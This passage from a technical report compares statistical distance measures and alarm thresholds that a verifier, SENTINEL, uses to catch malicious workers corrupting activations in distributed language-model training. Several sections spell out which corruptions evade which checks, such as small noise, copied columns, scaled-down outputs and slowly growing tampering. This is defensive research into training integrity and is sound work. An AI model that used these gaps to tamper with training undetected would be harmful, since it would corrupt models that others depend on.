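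The earlier shift of length 10 gives the same sliced distance, about 0.25, whether it lies in one coordinate or is spread over all 1,024, because random directions favour no coordinate. The mean absolute difference is 10/1,024, or 0.0098, when the whole shift is in one coordinate. When the shift is spread evenly, every coordinate moves by 0.3125, so the mean absolute difference is 32 times as large. The largest KS statistic instead falls, from almost 1 in the single shifted column to 0.12 when the shift is spread out. The z-scored distance is 0.09 for the single-coordinate shift but zero for the even shift, because z-scoring subtracts the table's mean, which includes the even shift.

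Bischoff and colleagues tested the sliced distance's weakness at detecting small, concentrated shifts. They moved one coordinate by 1, drew 10,000 points for each table and increased the number of coordinates from 5 to 1,000. At high dimension, only a classifier trained to tell the tables apart could still separate shifted tables from unshifted ones, while the sliced distance and MMD with a fixed bandwidth could not. They used *p* = 2, but the difficulty can be seen at *p* = 1, where such a shift in 1,000 dimensions gives a distance of 0.025, compared with about 0.018 by chance. They also report that the sliced distance did much better when all coordinates changed. This is probably because moving each of 1,000 coordinates by 1 makes the shift about 32 times as long as moving only one.

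**Independent noise.** Noise with standard deviation σ raises the variance of each projection from 1 to 1 + σ², so the sliced distance is

*SW*₁ = √(2/π) × (√(1 + σ²) − 1)

For small σ this is about 0.4σ², so halving the noise cuts the distance to a quarter. Noise of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.094, well above chance. Noise of 0.1 gives only 0.004 and would raise the measured value from about 0.0164 to 0.0168. The mean absolute difference from the original table is 0.8σ, or 0.08 for the weaker noise, but computing it too requires the original table.

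In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) measured the smallest amount of noise that several tests would typically detect at 95% confidence. They used tables of 50,000 rows with 20 correlated normal coordinates of variance 1. The smallest detectable noise had a standard deviation of 0.17 for the Fréchet distance, 0.29 for the sliced distance, and 0.32 for the average of the KS statistics. For MMD it was 0.74, though they used a polynomial kernel, which can't distinguish distributions that agree in their first four moments.

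**Changed correlations.** Suppose a faulty worker overwrites every second column with a copy of its neighbour. Each column still has the right distribution, so KS tests on single columns detect nothing. The sliced distance responds only weakly, because a random direction mixes 512 such pairs and their effects mostly cancel. The distance is 0.014, which would raise the measured value from 0.016, the level due to sampling error alone, to about 0.022. The Fréchet distance uses every covariance directly and rises to 24.5, compared with about 6.5 by chance.

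Grossi and colleagues found a similar ranking when they shuffled part of each column independently, which weakens correlations without changing the values in each column. In the 20-coordinate test, the Fréchet distance detected the change when they shuffled 0.5% of the entries, the sliced distance at 2.8%, and MMD at 3.1%. The averaged KS statistic can't detect such shuffling.

The sliced distance can miss a drastic change in the shape of each coordinate's distribution. For example, replacing every activation by its sign turns each entry into 1 or −1. The mean stays 0, the variance stays 1, and independent coordinates stay uncorrelated, so the Fréchet distance is zero. The sliced distance is below 0.001 because each projection adds up 1,024 small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is almost exactly normal both before and after the change. A KS test on any single column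 easily detects the change, with a statistic of 0.34. In a real network the coordinates are correlated and taking signs would alter the correlations, so the sliced distance would probably be somewhat larger.

Experiments by Grossi and colleagues also show this loss of detail. When the data formed several clusters, the averaged KS statistic detected shifts about a tenth the size of the smallest that the sliced distance could detect, and noise about 1/26 the size. They attribute this to the KS test's sensitivity to distributions with several peaks. But a KS test on random projections was nearly as insensitive as the sliced distance, so most of the loss seems to come from mixing the coordinates, which blurs narrow peaks.

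### A few very large coordinates

Unlike these idealized tables, transformer activations contain a few extreme values. McClendon and colleagues describe a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, at a single token position, and that hardly change from one input to the next. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the definition that an activation is "massive" if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds such outliers mainly in a few fixed coordinates, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

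Maximum activation values vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found these outliers even in small models, with 160 and 290 million parameters.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the sliced distance. Suppose that ordinary entries have a standard deviation of 1 and that one coordinate of the first token in each text is 8,000. Projecting onto a random direction keeps about 2.5% of that value on average, so the row lands about 200 units from zero, while nearly all other rows lie within 4 units. Moving one such row back among the others adds 200/12,288, or 0.016, to the distance. Two clean tables differ by that much by chance, so one more full stop with a massive activation could roughly double the clean value.

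Very large values distort the z-scored distance even more. With 12 texts in the batch, 12 of the table's 12.6 million entries would account for 98% of its variance, and z-scoring would shrink all the others by a factor of about eight. The same 12 entries would add less than 0.01 to the table's average absolute value. They have almost no influence on the sign flip ratio or on KS tests, where a very large value counts no more than a moderately large one.

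Other outliers affect nearly every row. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds "outlier dimensions", coordinates with extreme values for most inputs, in the last layer of many language models. If one of 1,024 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that coordinate contributes on average almost ten times as much to the variance of a projection as all the others combined. The difference that arises by chance between clean tables then rises from 0.016 to about 0.046, which makes changes in the other coordinates harder to detect.

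One remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before projecting. The verifier should use the reference's standard deviations for both tables, because dividing each table by its own would hide rescaling. This puts outlier dimensions on the same scale as the others, but it works less well for massive activations, which are rare even within their own column. For those, the verifier could check the first token and similar tokens separately. Leaving them out would let an attacker tamper with them undetected. A KS test on each projection is another option, since 12 rows in 12,288 can change it by at most 0.1%, but unlike the sliced distance, it doesn't measure how far the points have moved.

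Massive activations are fairly predictable once they have formed. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the vector of a token that carries one keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. McClendon and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, the coordinates that carry massive activations differ between runs and settle after about 4,000 to 5,000 training steps. A reference from before that point may have its largest values in the wrong columns.

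### Tests on embeddings from real networks

Most published comparisons use embeddings, which are activations from one layer of a trained network that represent a text or an image. These comparisons test for natural drift or differences between datasets, not for tampering between machines.

Bischoff and colleagues compared real images with images from a diffusion model, using 2,048 activations per image from the image classifier InceptionV3. The sliced distance separated the two kinds even in small samples, whereas the Fréchet distance needed more than 2,000 images. In a second test, the Fréchet distance was larger between two sets of non-dog images than between a set of dogs and a set of non-dogs. The sliced distance, MMD and a trained classifier all gave the correct order. The Fréchet distance may have done worse partly because it uses a covariance matrix, which for 2,048 coordinates has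 about 2.1 million distinct entries that are hard to estimate from small samples.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriftLens, the best-known detector built on the Fréchet distance. DriftLens deals with this problem by reducing the dimension of a classifier's embeddings, usually keeping only the 150 principal components along which the reference data vary most. It then computes the Fréchet distance between each window of new data and the reference, both for the window as a whole and for each predicted label.

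Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of models and datasets for text, images and speech. In each drifted window, 5% to 20% of the samples came from a new source. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean windows and on drifted ones. On the larger datasets, DriftLens averaged 0.82, while MMD, KS and two other tests scored between 0.55 and 0.57. On the smaller datasets, it averaged 0.92 and the best alternative averaged 0.69. DriftLens took at most 0.2 seconds per window.

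The comparison somewhat favours DriftLens, which set its threshold from 10,000 simulated clean windows, while the other detectors ran with default settings and MMD used a reduced reference set to save time. The comparison did not include the sliced distance. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only means and covariances. It also keeps only 150 components, so it misses any change perpendicular to all of them. This matters more for security than for natural drift.

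Other work uses several measures together. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a KS test to a classifier's output scores and MMD to its embeddings, because the embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for searching collections of embeddings, reports three distances between stored texts and search queries. For one dataset, the sliced distance with *p* = 2 was 0.0004 between two samples of stored texts and 0.0176 between texts and queries. For the same two comparisons, the Fréchet distance was 0.038 and 0.532, and MMD was 0.002 and 0.208. All three are much larger between texts and queries, but the ratios don't show which would make the best detector, because that depends on how much each value varies between clean samples.

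The largest recent comparison uses retail data instead of activations. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected artificial drift into a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol and monitored 11 columns. When the drift was strong, the sliced distance with 25 directions flagged 83% of the affected segments, and MMD with random Fourier features flagged 80%. The sliced distance also flagged about 10% of unaffected segments, compared with 3% for MMD, but the researchers had set only MMD's threshold from drift-free data. Neither method could detect weak drift, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

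KS tests on single columns raised an alarm in every segment, with or without drift. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and the new data for reasons unrelated to the drift, and they alone determined the result because the test used the largest statistic from any column. The same problem could occur with activations if one coordinate drifts harmlessly while the rest do not change.

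### The measures side by side

The values below are calculated for the idealized table of 1,024 independent coordinates. The KS column shows the largest value over all coordinates, and MMD² uses a Gaussian kernel with σ set to the typical distance between points. The last row compares two clean tables of 12,288 rows for different texts. This comparison matters most for the three entry-by-entry measures, because many corruptions give lower values than two clean batches do. Using an averaged reference lowers the clean values but also makes these measures respond less to corruption. For example, the even shift of length 10 then raises the mean absolute difference only from 0.80 to 0.84.

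The sliced distance also needs such a baseline, because a value of 0.25 means different things in layers whose activations differ in size. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore divides the sliced distance between two sets of image embeddings by the variation within one of them, so a ratio near 1 indicates similar distributions.

| Change | Sliced distance | Mean absolute difference | Z-scored distance | Signs flipped | Largest KS | Fréchet distance | MMD² |
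|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value doubled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0.16 | 32 | 0.17 |
| Every value negated | 0 | 1.60 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows reordered | 0 | 1.13 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift of length 10 in one coordinate | 0.25 | 0.0098 | 0.09 | 0.05% | 1.00 | 10 | 0.029 |
| Shift of length 10 spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0 | 12% | 0.12 | 10 | 0.029 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 15% | 0.027 | 3.8 | 0.0022 |
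| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.000004 |
| Every second column a copy of its neighbour | 0.014 | 0.56 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 24.5 | 0.00007 |
| Every value replaced by its sign | below 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.34 | 0 | about 0 |
| No corruption, different text | 0.016 | 1.13 | 2 | 50% | 0.025 | 6.5 | about 0 |

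## Turning a distance into an alarm

A verifier that measures a sliced distance of 0.03 needs a threshold to decide whether that is too large. A fixed threshold works for some data. *WWAggr* (Stepikin, Romanenkova and Zaytsev, 2025) detects sudden changes in data streams by applying the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance to the scores of several neural networks. Those scores lie between 0 and 1, so the distance does too. Once the networks are calibrated, any threshold near 0.5 gives close to the best results. Activations have no such natural scale, so the threshold for each layer has to come from the distances between honest batches, which are never zero.

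### Why two honest batches differ

The size of this chance difference follows from the description of *W*₁ as the area between two cumulative curves. Take two samples of *n* independent values from a standard normal distribution, whose true cumulative curve is Φ(*x*). At any point *x*, the gap between the two samples' curves has mean zero and variance 2Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))/*n*. For large *n* the gap is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up the gaps over all *x* gives

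expected *W*₁ ≈ (2/√(π*n*)) ∫ √(Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))) d*x*

The integral is about 1.61, so the expected distance is about 1.8/√*n*. That is 0.18 for 100 values, 0.018 for 10,000, and 0.016 for the 12,288 rows of a SENTINEL table. These figures assume the projections have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance scales with that standard deviation. Adding rows lowers the expected distance, but adding directions doesn't, because every direction has the same expected value.

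Dependence between tokens of the same text raises the expected distance. If any two of the *m* tokens in a text have correlation *r*, the variance of an average over the table is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent tokens. With 1,024 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is 11.2, so the 12,288 rows are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. Each point on a cumulative curve is also an average, the share of values below *x*, so roughly the same correction applies to the distance. The expected value rises from 0.016 to about 0.055. A verifier that used the formula for independent rows would therefore flag every honest batch as suspicious.

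### The spread of honest distances

Judging a distance of 0.022 requires knowing how much honest distances vary, as well as their average of 0.016. If they usually lie between 0.015 and 0.018, then 0.022 is strong evidence of a change, but it is unremarkable if they range from 0.005 to 0.03.

For a single direction and independent normal values, the standard deviation of the honest distance is about 0.63/√*n*, or 35% of its mean. With 12,288 rows, the standard deviation is 0.0057. In the idealized table of 1,024 independent coordinates, the chance errors along different directions are almost independent, so averaging over 50 directions cuts the standard deviation to about 0.0008. Overwriting every second column with its neighbour raises the expected distance from 0.016 to 0.022, an increase of one standard deviation with one direction and seven with 50. Adding noise of 0.1 raises the distance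 by only 0.0004, or half a standard deviation with 50 directions. For that increase to equal two standard deviations, we would need about 800 directions.

Extra directions help less with real activations. If one outlier coordinate accounts for most of the variance, every projection mainly measures that coordinate, so the errors are correlated. The spread then stays near 35% of the mean however many directions the verifier uses.

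The shape of the spread matters too. Clément-Cottuz, Bérar and Gasso (2026), in *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples*, simulated 10 million pairs of normal samples on a line and computed the squared distance for *p* = 2. The results closely follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the right, so unusually large honest values are more common than unusually small ones. For samples of 20 to 500 values, the error at the 95% point is at most 0.3 percentage points. This gives a threshold that honest samples exceed with probability α:

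threshold = σ² exp(μₙ + τₙ *z*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the data, *z* is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and μₙ and τₙ come from the simulations for each sample size.

The formula needs normal data and a known σ. When Clément-Cottuz and colleagues estimated σ from the reference sample, false alarms became more frequent. To get a real false-alarm rate of 5% with 40 values per sample, they had to set the nominal rate to 3.8%. They also found that if the second sample has a slightly smaller standard deviation than the first, the test raises an alarm less often than it does for two identical distributions. A smaller spread means fewer extreme values, and extreme values contribute much of the distance between samples from the same distribution. A batch whose activations have shrunk slightly could therefore appear closer to the reference than an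 unchanged batch.

### The permutation test

Tran and Schreuder avoid assumptions about the shape of the data by comparing the measured distance with distances computed from the same rows under random labels. Their test has five steps:

1. Pool the rows of both tables.
2. Draw *L* random directions and compute the sliced distance between the two original tables.
3. Randomly divide the pooled rows into two new tables of the original sizes and compute the distance between them, using the same directions.
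4. Repeat the third step *B* times.
5. Raise an alarm if the original distance exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of all *B* + 1 distances, including the original.

If both tables come from the same distribution and their rows are independent, the original division is one of many equally likely ones. Its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 values, apart from ties. With *B* = 200 and α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm only if the original distance is among the ten largest of 201, which happens at most 10/201 = 4.98% of the time. This bound holds for any sample size and any number of directions. In 2,000 trials with two samples of 50 points in 60 dimensions, the measured false alarm rates were 4.98%, 4.84% and 4.96% for three choices of *L*.

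The random divisions add only modest computation, because the projections need computing and sorting only once, and each division then takes a single pass through the sorted lists. For two SENTINEL tables and 50 directions, projection takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, and 200 divisions add about 250 million steps. But a lower permitted false alarm rate requires more divisions. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999, or about 12 billion steps.

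Controlling false alarms is of little use if the test misses real changes. Tran and Schreuder prove that, for data inside a ball of radius *D*, the test detects a difference with any chosen probability once

*SW*ₚᵖ ≥ *C*/√min(*L*, *n*)

where *n* is the number of rows in the smaller table and *C* depends on *D*, *p*, *B* and the two error rates. They also prove that no test can improve on the rate 1/√*n* for all such distributions. The minimum in the formula means that *L* should grow with *n*. With 50 directions, the guarantee for 12,288 rows is no better than for 50.

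The constant is also very loose for activations. One part of the proof bounds the average distance between randomly divided tables by 4√2 *D*/√*n* for *p* = 1. Rows of the idealized table have length 32, so *D* must be at least 32 and the bound is at least 181/√*n*, about 100 times the actual 1.8/√*n*. The theorem therefore establishes how the test improves with more data, but a verifier can't use it to work out how small a corruption the test will catch.

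Tran and Schreuder's experiments used tables much smaller than a language model's. They compared their test with MMD using three kernels and with a projected Wasserstein test that learns a three-dimensional projection. In one task, two of 60 normal coordinates had a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 1. The learned projection did best, and the sliced distance was competitive with MMD using Gaussian or Laplace kernels. In another, points came either from the surface of a five-dimensional ball or from its whole volume. MMD with the Laplace kernel did best, and the sliced distance clearly beat both MMD with the Gaussian kernel and the learned projection. The sliced distance also distinguished images of the digit 6 from a mixture containing 15% nines.

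The sliced Wasserstein test did worse than all three versions of MMD when the change was a shift of the mean in normal data, with *L* between half and twice the sample size. More directions improved its power but required more computation. Its weaker performance fits the earlier calculation that a random direction captures only a small part of a shift.

For a verifier, the main difficulty is exchangeability, which means that shuffling rows between the tables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Tokens from the same text violate this condition. Shuffling single rows spreads each text over both new tables, making them more alike than two honest batches. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, the shuffled distances would be around 0.016 and the distance between honest batches around 0.055, so the test would raise a false alarm almost every time. Shuffling whole texts solves this. With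 twelve texts in each table, there are 2.7 million ways to divide them, which give about 1.35 million different distances because swapping the two tables doesn't change the distance.

Training causes a second violation, because honest activations drift away from a stored reference. Given enough rows, the test will correctly detect this drift, since it tests for any difference, not specifically for tampering. The test also doesn't suit SENTINEL's moving-average reference, which is not a sample of activations. Replicas of one stage come closest to meeting the condition, because at any step they have the same weights and process randomly drawn texts. A verifier could compare the 12 texts of one replica with the 84 texts of the other seven, provided most of those replicas are honest.

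### Detecting a change over time

Change-point detectors compare new data with recent data, so they can follow slow drift. *WATCH* (Faber, Corizzo and colleagues, 2022), an early detector based on the Wasserstein distance, stores a set of past batches and measures how far each batch is from the whole set. Its threshold is a fixed multiple of the largest of these distances, so a single odd batch can raise the threshold for as long as that batch is stored. After an alarm, the method discards the stored data and starts again from the new batch. That makes sense for a sensor whose surroundings have changed, but a verifier that did this would accept the corrupted activations as its new reference.

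Jacob and colleagues use the sliced distance and let the threshold follow the data. At each time step they take a window of recent observations, split it into an older and a newer half, and project both onto the same random directions. Each direction gives one squared distance, with *p* = 2. They then fit a Gamma distribution, a family of skewed distributions on the positive numbers, by matching two moments:

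shape = mean² / variance, rate = mean / variance

The Gamma distribution has a theoretical basis when the change is mainly a shift of the mean. The projections of such a shift are roughly normal in high dimensions, so their squares roughly follow a Gamma distribution with shape ½. Other changes have a more complicated limit, which the Gamma distribution only approximates.

The detector averages the fitted parameters over recent steps and uses the (1 − *q*) quantile of the resulting distribution as its limit. It also keeps a running total of the average distances and raises an alarm if the total grows by more than the limit. The old total is on both sides of this comparison and cancels, so the alarm depends only on the newest distance (in the published pseudocode, on the sum of the newest two). The procedure therefore accumulates less evidence than a classical cumulative-sum detector, in which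 many small deviations can add up to an alarm.

The value *q* is not a false alarm rate. Jacob and colleagues describe the limit as a calibration rule without a guaranteed error rate, partly because successive windows overlap and the theory assumes ideal conditions. Another reason is that the Gamma distribution describes how the distance varies between directions at one moment, while the alarm depends on the average over all directions. That average, taken over hundreds or thousands of directions, varies far less from step to step than the distance varies between directions. For a pure shift, the 95% quantile is 3.84 times the mean, a level the average would rarely reach by chance.

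This may explain why the detector raises so few false alarms. On streams of images that all showed the same digit, it raised practically none for *q* up to 0.05, and more at higher values. On four real datasets with genuine changes, Jacob and colleagues report at least 48% fewer false alarms on average than with popular alternatives. In streams of digits where the class changed, the detector raised 0.13 false alarms per sequence, compared with 0.33 for the best alternatives with a reported figure. Its average delay there was 11.8 images, while two other methods needed only 6 to 7. In recordings of human movement from a segmentation challenge, it had the fewest false alarms, 0.09 per sequence, and the shortest delay, 39 time steps.

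The trade-off is that the method misses some changes. In another set of movement data, the segments it found had an average overlap score of 0.56 with the true ones, compared with 0.82 for a kernel method. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower score to their cautious settings, which merge neighbouring segments.

The projections can also help locate a change, because the directions with the largest distances give more weight to the coordinates that moved. In a test with 50 coordinates, ten of which had shifted, this method identified 68% of the ten when the shifts were at most 0.2 and 95% when they were at most 2. A verifier might use the identified coordinates to distinguish harmless drift in one outlier coordinate from damage to the whole layer.

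However, a change-point detector marks only the moment of change. Once the window has moved past it, both halves contain the new data and the distance falls back to normal. An attacker who has sent false activations since before monitoring began causes no change, and one who increases the corruption slowly enough may stay below the limit at every step.

### Fences around the median

SENTINEL keeps a record of recent honest distances and flags a new one that lies too far from their median. For each stage and measure, Dolatabadi and colleagues compute the quartiles *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the recorded distances lie. The rule flags a worker if

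|distance − *q*₂| ≥ *k*(*q*₃ − *q*₁)

The difference *q*₃ − *q*₁ is the interquartile range. Unlike the standard deviation, or the maximum used in WATCH, it changes little when a few values are extreme, so a handful of corrupted batches in the record can't move the fences far.

The rule resembles the fences that the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1977 and starts with his usual multiplier, *k* = 1.5. But it measures from the median instead of the outer quartiles, which makes the fences narrower. If the honest distances are normally distributed, Tukey's fences lie 2.7 standard deviations from the median and exclude 0.7% of the values, while SENTINEL's lie 2.0 standard deviations away and exclude 4.3%. The multiplier therefore has to be increased before the rule is usable.

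Suppose the record contains eleven distances:

0.0150, 0.0155, 0.0158, 0.0160, 0.0162, 0.0164, 0.0166, 0.0168, 0.0170, 0.0173, 0.0190

The median is 0.0164, the quartiles are 0.0159 and 0.0169, and the interquartile range is 0.0010. With *k* = 1.5, the fences are at 0.0149 and 0.0179. The honest value 0.0190 is above the upper fence, so the false alarm rate is one in eleven, or 9%.

A loop then adjusts *k* automatically. It multiplies *k* by 1.1 while the share of recorded distances outside the fences is above a target, and by 0.9 if the share is far below the target, for at most ten rounds in each direction. In the example, six increases bring *k* to 2.66 and the fences to 0.0137 and 0.0191, so all eleven values fall between them. A distance of 0.022, like the one from the duplicated columns, still raises an alarm, but the 0.0168 expected after adding noise of 0.1 does not.

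The lower fence catches a worker that returns a copy of the reference. The copy's distance would be zero, which no honest worker's batch achieves, but a test that flags only large distances would accept it.

The main experiments use a target false alarm rate of 0.01% for activations, and other configurations use 0.1% or 1%. The record holds at most 800 distances, from the last 100 steps of eight workers, so a single distance outside the fences already gives a rate of 0.125%. The loop therefore can't measure a rate of 0.01%, and in effect it places the fences close to the most extreme distance in the record.

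The record is also biased, because after the initial training period it includes only distances that pass the check. Legitimate but unusual values are left out, so the measured false alarm rate is lower than the real one, and the loop may narrow the fences further. An optional last step limits this narrowing by setting a minimum gap between each fence and the median, defined as a percentage of the median. The main experiments use 15% for activations, which would be 0.0025 in the example, slightly less than the gap the loop produced.

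Because old values leave the record, the fences can follow gradual drift. Dolatabadi and colleagues add a majority rule for sudden changes that affect all workers. If more than half of the workers at a stage exceed the fences in the same step, the verifier treats this as natural drift and cancels the flags. The rule relies on their assumption that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are malicious.

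They illustrate the fences with the sliced distance at layer 13 while two workers randomly flip 1% of the signs in their activations. The workers start flipping signs at steps 1,600 and 4,411, and the verifier flags both immediately. The distance probably responds because some coordinates of the real activations have means far from zero, unlike those in the idealized table.

### Many checks, many false alarms

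A false alarm rate that sounds low for one check can be far too high for a whole training run. If each of *m* independent checks has false alarm rate β, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

Clément-Cottuz and colleagues use this formula to combine tests on several projections. To keep the overall probability at α, each test has to use β = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*), which is close to the Bonferroni value α/*m* when α is small.

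The main SENTINEL experiments produce 128 tables of activations per step. Verification begins after the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, so it covers 4,000 steps and 512,000 tables. The values below are for the sliced distance alone, assuming that every worker is honest and that the distances are independent and normally distributed.

| Multiplier *k* | False alarm rate per table | Chance of a false alarm in one step | Expected false alarms in 4,000 steps |
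|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 99.6% | 22,000 |
| 1.91 | 1% | 72% | 5,120 |
| 2.44 | 0.1% | 12% | 512 |
| 2.88 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 51 |
| 3.95 | 0.00001% | 0.0013% | 0.05 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the verifier would wrongly flag 51 tables. SENTINEL also uses three other measures and applies all four to both activations and their gradients, so each table gets eight checks instead of one. If each check had the same false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms would be about 410.

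Dependence between the checks doesn't change these expected numbers, but it makes false alarms arrive in clusters. An unusual text passes through all the stages of its pipeline and can cause an alarm at several of them. Drift in the shared weights can push all eight replicas of a stage towards the fence at once.

Keeping the chance of any false alarm from the sliced distance to 5% over the whole run would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10 million per check, as in the last row. None of the three methods can establish such a rate from the data available. A permutation test would need about 10 million random divisions, and two tables of 12 texts allow only 1.35 million different ones. A record of 800 distances contains almost no information about events that rare, so a multiplier of 3.95 depends entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution and would be too low if the right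 tail were longer. SENTINEL instead tolerates some false alarms and normally bans a worker only after several violations.

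## How SENTINEL checks activations passed between machines

SENTINEL applies its fences at every training step to every table that passes between stages. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' main setup, each of a language model's 16 layers is its own stage, and eight workers hold copies of each stage.

### Whom the system trusts

All traffic between stages goes through the verifiers. They belong to whoever organizes the training and don't need graphics processors.

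Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the workers at any one stage are dishonest. With eight workers per stage, that means three at most. They also assume at first that attackers don't coordinate, but relax this assumption in some experiments.

An organizer who assigns strangers to stages at random can't be sure of an honest majority everywhere. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that with *p* stages of *d* workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number *b* of malicious workers satisfies

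*b* ≤ *dp*/2 − *p*√((*d*/2) ln(*p*/ε))

For 16 stages of eight workers and ε = 5%, the right-hand side is about −13, so the result guarantees nothing for the main setup. The guarantee would need 47 workers per stage to cover a run with 25% malicious workers. The bound is cautious, but a direct calculation still gives an 8% chance that at least one of the 16 stages lacks an honest majority if each worker has a 10% chance of being malicious, and an 86% chance if each has a 25% chance. The experiments avoid the problem by placing a fixed number of attackers in each stage.

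Honest workers always run both ends of the model, which are the first layer and the last two in the experiments. The first layer receives the training text and the last two compute the loss, so an attacker there could poison the data or change the labels, and checks between stages might not detect it. Untrusted workers can run the other 13 of the 16 stages.

Honest workers also carry out the first 1,000 steps, which give the verifiers a clean reference and record of distances. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that organizers commonly start a run under their own control anyway. In their example, a 40-layer model begins on 40 of the organizer's machines, and 280 volunteers add seven more replicas once training is stable. The organizer's replica stays in the run, partly so that training can continue if volunteers drop out.

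### Checking one table

After the warm-up, eight workers at, say, stage 5 each process a different batch of 12 texts and send the verifier their tables. The verifier compares every table with its reference, which is an exponential moving average (EMA) of earlier tables:

*m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*h̄*ₜ

Here *m*ₜ is the reference after step *t*, and *h̄*ₜ is the entry-by-entry average of that step's unflagged tables. The decay rate β is 0.9 for activations, so the newest step contributes 10% of the reference and the influence of older steps halves about every 6.6 steps. For activation gradients, β is 0.8 and the influence halves about every three steps.

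Each comparison uses all four measures: the mean absolute difference, the z-scored distance, the sign flip ratio and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The verifier flags the worker if any of the four values lies outside its fences.

The verifier compares each table with *m*ₜ₋₁, the reference from the previous step, so a table can't influence its own test. It then updates the reference with the tables that passed. A false table that passes shifts the reference only slightly, because each of eight workers contributes 1.25% of the reference at each step. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if a share γ of the workers add errors of length at most ε to their activations, the reference moves by at most γε, however long they continue. With three attackers among eight workers, this limit is 0.375ε.

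Updating the reference takes little computation, since the verifier only reads each entry and adds it to an average. Computing the sliced distance takes more, depending on the number of projections. The published hyperparameter table gives the decay rates, starting multipliers, target false alarm rates and minimum gaps for each model size, but not the number of projections. Without that number, we can't calculate how long each check takes or how widely distances should vary for honest machines. The calculations below assume 50 projections where the number matters.

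### A reference with almost no spread

The reference has the same shape as a table of activations, but each of its rows is an average of many tokens' activation vectors. Row 500, for instance, averages the vectors of whatever tokens were in row 500 for eight workers over many steps. Averaging preserves what these tokens have in common and cancels most of their differences, so the rows of the reference vary much less than those of a table from an honest worker.

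The effect is large in a calculation made for this report, which assumes an idealized table of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging eight independent tables divides the variance by 8, and the moving average divides it again by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9. The reference is therefore as smooth as an average of 152 independent tables, and its entries have a standard deviation of 1/√152, or about 0.08.

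On a line, the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is √(2/π) times the difference between their standard deviations. An honest table is thus

0.80 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.73

from the reference, although nothing is wrong with it. A table of zeros is only 0.80 × 0.08, or about 0.065, away. By this measure, a worker that does no work at all is about 11 times closer to the reference than an honest one.

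The lower fence is therefore needed to catch zeros as well as copies of the reference. Dolatabadi and colleagues first describe their test as flagging any distance above a threshold τ, which would miss the zeros, but their algorithms use both an upper and a lower fence.

The sign flip ratio might also catch a worker that sends zeros, because PyTorch, the software used in the experiments, assigns zero a sign of 0, which matches neither a positive nor a negative entry. A worker that multiplies honest activations by 0.1 avoids this check, since scaling leaves the signs and z-scored values unchanged. Its sliced distance falls to 0.015 and its mean absolute difference falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so only the lower fences can catch it.

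The next table compares the averaged reference with a simpler alternative, a single honest table for different text. These values are also calculated for the idealized table, not measured from SENTINEL. The last column applies the minimum gap that the main experiments use for activations, which is 15% of the median. With an honest median of 0.733, the lower fence can be no higher than 0.62 and the upper fence no lower than 0.84.

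| Worker's output | Distance from an honest table | Distance from the averaged reference | Outside the 15% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.016 | 0.733 | No |
| All zeros | 0.80 | 0.065 | Yes |
| Copy of the averaged reference | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |
| Every value halved | 0.40 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Every value doubled | 0.80 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Shift of length 2 | 0.05 | 0.735 | No |
| Shift of length 10 | 0.25 | 0.77 | No |
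| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.737 | No |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.83 | No |
| Every second column a copy of its neighbour | 0.022 | 0.733 | No |

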